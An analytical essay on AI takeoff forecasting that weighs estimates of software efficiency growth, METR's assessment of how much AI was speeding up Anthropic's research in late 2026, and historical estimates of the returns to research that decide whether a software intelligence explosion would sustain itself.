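Benchmarks cause trouble as well, because models soon reach the top of them and long comparisons become impossible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, rising along an S-shaped curve. They then related capability C to training compute F:

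C = k log F + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same software. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families each include four such models, and the average k is 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rises by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k gives 1.77. Because the logarithm is natural, that is equivalent to compute growing by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6x, a year.

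The result is very sensitive to k. The three families imply rates of about 5x, 4x and 20x, and statistical error widens the range to 1x to 50x. The 20x figure comes from LLaMA 3.1, whose k is only 0.12. A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes less of the observed improvement to added compute and therefore more to software, and it makes each unit of software improvement equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate also rises, to 9x, if they follow the models with the best software at each date instead of the most capable ones.

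The highest estimates are of a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes each level on an index of ten benchmarks, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The individual slopes in the full post range from 2x to 30,000x a year, which weakens confidence in any single number.

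Rohin Shah, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, first objected that the high figures came from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software. The post's author reran the analysis without them and still got 16x and 44x, and Shah conceded the point. His other objections are stronger: newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift part of the compute from training to use. Shah still agrees that 3x is too low for catch-up. When asked for a forecast, he expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to fall about 13-fold in a year, which the post's author also thought quite likely.

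Takeoff speed depends on how fast the frontier advances, not how fast other developers catch up. A developer that is catching up can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match (distillation), and it already knows that the target is achievable. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Developers at the frontier can't distil from a model that doesn't exist yet, so their progress is probably slower.

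Estimates that agree may not support each other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 3x a year, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has guessed about 4x, and a study of falling prices also found 3x. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the price study measures the cost of running models, and that distillation explains most of the fall. Ho's own best guess, counting all training compute, is 10x a year with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says it could easily change.

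### Gains that appear only at scale

If software efficiency grew 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But the two designs do not look that different.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000x. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations behind that gain. They trained small models with and without individual changes, such as new optimisers and new ways to encode the position of words. Together, the tested changes gave a gain of 7.9x over an LSTM, the pre-transformer design. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other people's estimates for changes outside these experiments brought the total to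 about 76x, still far below 22,000x.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grows with scale, as it did in Droppo and Elibol's earlier comparison. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a 352x efficiency gain from the switch to transformers. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. With the smaller changes, the total comes to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent changes, transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

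The estimate's main weakness is that it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Small errors in the slope of the extrapolated line would therefore change the estimate a lot. Few people have worked on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the difference.

If the pattern is real, the software efficiency multiplier depends on the amount of compute, and its growth rate depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that use "mixture of experts" (a design that activates only part of the network for each word), each trained with more compute than the last but without any new inventions. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2x compared with ordinary transformers.

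This makes it risky to multiply a growth rate for compute by a separate one for software. Suppose the 63% annual software gain occurred while compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. If the advantage follows a power law, the software gain falls to about 37% a year when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and to zero when the stock of chips is fixed. Past software progress may therefore be a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion.

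But scale cannot be the whole explanation. Ho points out that it fits badly with the year when capabilities rose but training compute hardly did. He thinks better data explains that year more easily.

### Data, reinforcement learning and thinking time

Beren Millidge makes the case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In Ho's summary, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend enormous sums on it.

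Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took a public model recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Here too the gains overlap, since the joint improvement was only 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total, rather than the 44x obtained by multiplying the two factors.

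The experiment probably understates progress at the frontier. It leaves out synthetic data, new sources of text and better tokenisers (which split text into units), and some improvements in model design help only larger models. But the share of progress that comes from better data may shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, whereas large ones need so much text that strict filtering leaves too little without repetition. The supply of text to curate is also finite, since most newer collections are selected from the same web crawl.

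Both this experiment and the best-known estimates concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning afterwards. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and improved its models for 18 months through post-training alone. The computation used for reinforcement learning counts as physical compute, while better training tasks and learning methods count as software, and developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to separate the two reliably. Progress from data also overlaps with progress from reinforcement learning. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because better-trained base models succeed often enough to earn some reward.

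Effective compute doesn't include inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. Ho and a co-author estimated that the first reasoning models brought the same gain as about ten times more pretraining compute. But these models also think for longer, so part of the apparent saving in training is compute shifted to each later use. Training efficiency can therefore grow fast even if AI is expensive to run.

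### How long the gap takes to cross

If compute grows 5x a year and software 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 1.18 OOMs. A gap of 4 OOMs then takes 4 / 1.18 = 3.4 years to close. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, assuming that the rates stay constant and AI does not speed up research.

| Compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, OOMs per year | Years for 1 OOM | Years for 4 OOMs | Years for 8 OOMs |
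|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 1.18 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 5x | 6x | 1.48 | 0.68 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 5x | 10x | 1.70 | 0.59 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 5x | 1.57x | 0.89 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 2.5x | 3x | 0.88 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 2.5x | 1.57x | 0.59 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 13 |

Davidson's rough estimate of eight years to cross a gap of 4 OOMs implies that effective compute grows only about 3.2x a year. At recent growth rates, crossing the same gap would take less than half as long, even without counting any speedup from AI contributing to research.

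Doubling the software growth rate from 3x to 6x shortens the time to close a 4-OOM gap by only about eight months, because that time depends on the logarithms of the growth rates. Slowing compute growth from 5x to 2.5x adds more than a year. If software gains depend on scale, software and compute growth would slow together, which makes the last row more plausible than it would be if they were independent.

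Some of the disagreement about software progress also cancels out. In the Rosetta Stone data, the most capable models improve by about 0.55 capability units a year whatever the value of k. A low k makes software progress look faster in units of compute, but it also puts more compute between any two levels of capability: one capability unit equals 2.6 OOMs at the average k and 3.6 at LLaMA 3.1's. A forecast that uses the 20x rate from LLaMA 3.1 should therefore also use a wider gap. Combining that rate with Davidson's 4 OOMs, which he reached by other means, would make takeoff look too short.

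### What would settle the software rate

Controlled retraining would help most. Researchers would train old and new methods from scratch on the same data, then train the same method on old and new data, and repeat both comparisons at several scales, such as 10^19, 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP. They would need to tune the old methods as much as the new ones to avoid overstating the new methods' savings. If a new method saves the same factor at each scale, forecasts can use a single multiplier. If the saving keeps growing, forecasts need a multiplier that rises with compute, and software progress will slow when compute growth does. Patel and Han's largest runs used about fifty million times less compute than Grok 4, so even one more careful comparison at 10^21 FLOP would be informative.

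Developers may already have better estimates of how fast effective compute grows. They test changes at several scales before a large training run, so their records should show how much compute each change saved and whether the saving held at full scale. The records would be useful for forecasting only if they included failed changes, separated gains due to data from gains due to algorithms, and counted the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic data. Figures from two or three companies for the same years would narrow the range of estimates more than another statistical fit to public benchmarks.

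## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The crossing times calculated so far leave out AI's help with research. As of late 2026, AI helps a good deal, but published figures for the speed-up range from 1.1x to 12x, largely because they measure different things. AI can make a person faster at a given task, increase the amount of research an organisation gets done, and make AI capabilities improve faster. Takeoff models need the last of these, the progress speed-up, which can be small even when the gain on single tasks is large.

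Suppose a researcher spends four days of a ten-day project writing code and the other six waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding twelve times as fast, it takes a third of a day, and the whole project takes 6.3 days. The researcher can then complete about 1.6 times as many projects as before. Even if coding took no time at all, that figure would rise only to about 1.7.

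Capabilities speed up even less than software does, because part of their growth comes from larger training runs. If compute grows 5x a year and software improves 3x, compute supplies 59% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If coding twelve times as fast then makes software improve 1.58 times as fast, and compute grows as before, overall progress is 0.59 + 0.41 × 1.58 = 1.24 times as fast.

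The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps the mix of work fixed. People do more of a task when it takes less time. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, cites an Anthropic researcher who said that needing a day or two of coding per idea used to deter people from some experiments, and that with AI's help they now try far more. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because it ignores how AI changes which work a company does.

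### Trials on single tasks

In 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up software developers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

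In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says they lost some of the time saved to fixing simple violations of the project's coding conventions. They expected to recover a lot of the gains with a setting that rings a bell when the AI finishes.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. Its finding about self-assessment is more likely to still hold, because the developers were wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down.

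The experiment behind the new data that METR (2026) reported in February had a selection problem. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A trial that misses those tasks underestimates the speed-up. In an extreme case, if AI halved the time for a third of tasks and made no difference to the rest, a trial without that third would show no effect.

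### What staff report

Anthropic has asked its staff how much its models speed up their work. The forum user wunan quotes an earlier system card (the technical document released with a new model) in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. For Mythos, a later and more capable model, the figure was 4x. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, users of the best internal model put the speed-up at about 12x, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before.

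These numbers don't show a trend in any well-defined quantity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question people had answered to produce the 4x figure and how long they had spent on it. The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls in which company staff voted with emoji. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

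More formal surveys have had problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that used a staff survey to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

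METR (2026) designed its own survey, with one question on how much faster people work with the AI tools of around March 2026 and three on how much more value they produce. The two can differ because someone may do a task five times faster when the task was hardly worth doing. METR still considers surveys a flawed complement to other evidence, since people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

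### Inferring research from code

Records of code don't depend on self-assessment. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa of METR concludes from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and all the standard economic models he applies give more than 2x. Others at METR disagree with him. He notes that Claude, Anthropic's AI, checked the mathematics but no other person did.

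Suppose, using weights invented for illustration, that research output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If the weight on code is 0.2 instead, output rises by a factor of only 1.5. If the weight is 0.4 but half of the code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of 1.7.

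People already disagreed about how much of the code was low-value. An earlier argument on Redwood Research's blog was that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that the quality of merged code would have to have fallen a long way for this to be true, even though developers at good organisations are still responsible for what they merge. The objection doesn't settle the matter, because correct code can still add little, such as a dashboard that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

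### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of capabilities comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free AI access from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

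Anthropic provided most of the data that METR asked for. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes the list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code volume and spending on AI agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the conclusion covers "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

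The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indexes combine many benchmarks into a single score, similar to Ho and colleagues' common scale for models and benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

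### How firm the index estimate is

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. METR tried other choices, and outsiders, including dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*, have redrawn its chart.

| How the trend is estimated | Recent growth relative to earlier growth |
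|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9x |
| Anthropic's estimate before the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| dprkay's fit with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.63x after the jump |

Most of METR's alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1x to 2.9x is a fairer summary than the interval. Much of the spread comes from assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Anthropic's models now solve most of these tasks, so their place on the scale depends heavily on how hard one assumes the few remaining tasks are.

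Analysts also have to choose which models to include in the fit. Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways in its test for acceleration. One keeps only models that beat every earlier release, and another keeps only the mainline numbered releases of three large developers.

METR's estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic had reported 1.7x in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a step up at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, though he grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for it.

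METR also argues against a jump alone. But dprkay's version shows that a jump followed by a more moderate acceleration fits quite well. The difference matters for takeoff because a jump from training a larger model adds a fixed amount of progress once, while a steeper slope adds more every month. The unreleased models seem roughly in line with the public ones. Where one of each shares a date, their scores differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

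Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which METR gives as a reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. If Anthropic's models had really been improving by 20 points a year before October 2025, the 29 points a year since then would be an acceleration of only 1.45x. METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

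In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, a pseudonymous AI writer develops the baseline problem into a rival explanation. The ECI of the best model available at each date started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar speedup until late 2025. It was about the same size and is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data. On this account, each company's progress sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic began later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because they weren't good enough then.

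This is a serious alternative explanation for late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role. Whether it also explains October 2026 is less clear. A one-time change of method should steepen the slope only once, whereas help from improving AI should keep steepening it, unless problems get harder at the same pace. According to nostalgebraist, the public data after the break look roughly linear, though they are sparse and noisy. METR saw evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, which favours a growing contribution from AI, but readers cannot check that evidence.

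A change in which company leads can also make an industry seem to accelerate when no single company has. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rises towards 10x a year as Anthropic's share increases. A chart of the best model at each date can show the same false acceleration when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

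Even a correct AECI trend may not carry over to ordinary work, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based curves greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so he can't show that benchmarks also exaggerate what its models can do. METR accepts that the focus on checkable tasks could lead it to overestimate the acceleration, but adds that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

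### AI's share of the acceleration

METR says confidently that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute still contributes to progress, but it contributes no more per year than before, so software has to account for the whole increase. With compute growing 5x a year and software 3x, doubling the overall pace means going from 1.18 OOMs of effective compute a year to 2.35. Compute still supplies 0.70 of these. Software then has to supply 1.65 instead of 0.48, which is about three and a half times as much. Even if software was already improving 10x a year, its pace has to rise 2.7-fold. (The calculation assumes that capability scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as in the model that Ho and colleagues used.)

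METR writes that a marked acceleration would have been surprising beforehand, because with diminishing returns and a reliance on growing compute, some other input would have to increase greatly to cause one. AI labour is an obvious candidate, since Anthropic's use of it grew enormously over the same months.

Factors other than AI may also have contributed to the acceleration. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A company can also speed up software progress by spending more on training data and reinforcement learning tasks. METR reviewed headcount, internal surveys and records that credit progress to particular staff, and asked researchers what had changed. Based on this evidence, it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but it calls the guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff have no consensus on the share.

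The 80% applies to the acceleration, not to progress as a whole. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help. The progress speed-up is then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7x. The same calculation gives 1.2x if the true acceleration is 1.3x, and 2.1x if it is 3x. These figures are slightly too low, because AI was already helping with research during the earlier period. At 1.7x, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take about two years instead of 3.4, provided the speed-up neither grew nor faded. (Whether it can sustain itself depends on the returns to research.)

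People did not expect a speed-up this large so soon. According to Zvi, METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Their surprise alone is not evidence against the estimate, but they had reasons to expect less, chiefly bottlenecks like those in the ten-day project. METR reports no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

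Readers can't retrace how METR reached 80%. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its general conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted evidence. It warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the argument.

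Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

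Anthropic's earlier public statements suggested a smaller speedup than its private ones. Its August Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true factor could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning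 threshold.

### Separating AI from other causes

A company could learn much more by giving a new internal model to a random half of its research teams two months early, while the other half kept the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, which avoids the problem that spoiled METR's follow-up trial. The company would choose a measure of success in advance, such as how much training compute each team's improvements save in reaching a given score. Engineers who did not know which teams had the new model could then rerun the improvements to check the savings.

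Comparing teams that use a new AI model with teams that use the previous one would show how much more the new model adds to research output. But teams share code and discoveries, so those with the old model could benefit indirectly from the new one, which would make the difference look too small. Teams also share chips. If those with the new model ran more experiments and left fewer chips for the rest, the difference would look too large, so each team would need a fixed allowance of compute.

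The effect on capabilities takes more work to establish. Researchers could list the changes that made the newest model better than the last, retrain small models with and without each change, and record whether people or AI had proposed, written and tested it. They would also have to count the improvement that came from new staff and purchased data. They would still have to judge how long each change would have taken without AI, but judgements about specific changes are easier to check than one about a whole company.

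The timing of progress offers an easier way to test whether AI is causing the acceleration. Anthropic knows when each model became available to most of its staff and how much they used it. If AI is the cause, progress should speed up some time after each better model arrives, and more so in the areas of research that use it most. If the cause is a single change in training methods, progress should speed up once and then continue at a steady rate. For the test to be fair, forecasters would have to choose the models, the benchmarks and the allowed delay before they see the next scores.

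Equally detailed data from OpenAI or Google, which also have coding agents, would help show whether the late 2025 break is specific to Anthropic. If companies that adopted agents at different times each sped up soon afterwards, the case that AI caused the speedup would be much stronger. If they instead sped up when they scaled reinforcement learning, much of METR's 80% would be due to the training method.

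## Whether research returns diminish too fast for the loop to sustain itself

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. As AI takes over more of the research, the pace could keep rising, or it could fall back as the easy improvements run out. Which happens depends mainly on r, the returns to research.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input R grows in proportion to software efficiency A, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the growth equation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^(l−b), where a low l means much duplicated work and a high b means that ideas quickly get harder to find. Since r = l/b, the exponent equals l(1 − 1/r).

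Suppose that l is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes four months.

| r | Second doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 40 months | 18 years |

After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient. Reaching that point takes a year and a half if r is 1.5 and almost two decades if r is 0.7, though the two cases look similar for the first few months. A lower l brings the outcomes closer together. With l at 0.5, the first five doublings take 16 months if r is 1.5 and 28 months if r is 0.7.

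At r = 1.5, the third doubling takes two and a half months, less than the roughly three months that a frontier training run lasts, and the tenth takes two weeks. Developers can improve a finished model without retraining it, but nobody knows by how much. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity within a finite time only if the time per loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. An r above 1 is therefore a better guide to whether progress accelerates than to how fast it eventually gets.

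### Estimating r from history

Researchers estimate r from years when people did the research. If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Suppose efficiency in some field doubled every nine months while the number of researchers doubled every twelve. Efficiency then doubled 1.33 times for each doubling of researchers, so r is 1.33.

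Research input is harder to measure than software efficiency because no one kept a record of how much work went into a field such as computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted the different people who had published papers in each field.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the main published estimates and adds his own. The lowest comes from *Estimating idea production* (2024), a survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast efficiency doubles in various domains with how fast research input grows. Davidson and Thomas Houlden followed it with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

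| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

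Ho and Whitfill also estimate the value for reinforcement learning, with an even wider interval of 0.38 to 2.71. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, which implies about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1 if the errors are normally distributed. The language model estimate is the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1. It is also the most relevant, but a few years of data from one field are limited evidence.

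There is less independent evidence than the number of estimates suggests. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that, like Eth and Davidson's paper, it draws heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). An error in those estimates would push both papers' results in the same direction.

Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, l is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, so progress that used to take a year takes five weeks.

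The l of 1.40 in this calculation is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if people never got in each other's way. Tadepalli's model rules this out by assumption. If l is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the tenfold increase takes 23 months instead of 17. This change is modest compared with the uncertainty in r, since an r below 1 would mean no acceleration at all.

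### Simulating the size of an explosion

Any explosion must eventually end, because software can only become so efficient. Davidson and Houlden combine the returns to research with two other uncertain quantities. They assume that the pace of progress jumps by a factor of 2 to 32 when AI takes over AI research, and that the limits of software lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) beyond that point. They put the chance that progress then accelerates at 60%. Repeatedly drawing values at random gives the following chances.

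| AI progress at the old pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The assumed ceiling is a major reason for the low chance of getting ten years' worth of progress. If compute grows 5x a year and software 3x, a year of ordinary progress is 1.18 OOMs of effective compute, and ten years' worth is almost 12 OOMs. A ceiling of 11 OOMs, the middle of the range, would allow only about nine years' worth, however high r was at the start. A ceiling of 6 OOMs would allow five.

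The initial jump could be large because the AI workforce could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), while AI on research tasks generates about 500,000 in the time a person works one day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies employ thousands. If the workforce became a thousand times larger and l were 0.5, progress would go 32 times as fast, which happens to be the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. (Their range goes much lower, which is sensible, because more researchers do not bring more compute for experiments.)

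A large initial speed-up doesn't make up for a low r. If the speed-up is 8x, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, and r is 1, the pace holds and three years' worth of progress takes four and a half months. If r is 1.5 and l is 1, it takes less than two months. If r is 0.7, the first year contains about two years' worth of progress, but the pace falls so fast that three years' worth takes roughly three years, as it would have on the old trend.

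### Weak points in the estimates

The most serious doubt about the estimates of r concerns compute. Software improved while developers were also using far more compute, and some improvements work only at a large scale. A statistical estimate that compares efficiency with the number of researchers attributes all of the improvement to the researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that this biases r upwards for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

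The bias would matter even if it were moderate. If growing compute was responsible for 28% of the measured software progress, an r of 1.39 falls to 1. The language model estimate of 1.89 falls to 1 if that share is 47%. Gundlach and colleagues attributed almost nine-tenths of the gain they could account for, measured logarithmically, to changes whose benefits depend on scale. Subtracting all of that would reduce r for language models to about 0.2.

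Subtracting the whole bias would be too harsh, though. On a fixed stock of chips, old inventions stop becoming more valuable, but researchers can still make new ones, and by then they will have enough chips for these to show large benefits at once. If someone had invented the transformer in a laboratory that already had 2023 levels of compute, most of its advantage would have appeared immediately. How much of the bias remains depends on how many such inventions are left to find at the existing scale.

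*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of the opposite possibility. In this example, capability equals training compute multiplied by either software quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. While both grow, better software appears to raise capability in proportion. If compute stops growing, software quality soon exceeds it, and further software improvements no longer raise capability. Data from the years of growth would not reveal this limit.

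Counting researchers can make the estimate of r too high or too low. Suppose the number of people publishing on computer vision grew by 40% a year, but much of the progress came from neighbouring fields, and the number of people in all these fields together grew by 60%. The correct r would be 0.90 instead of 1.26. If the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than computer vision, the correct r would be higher than 1.26.

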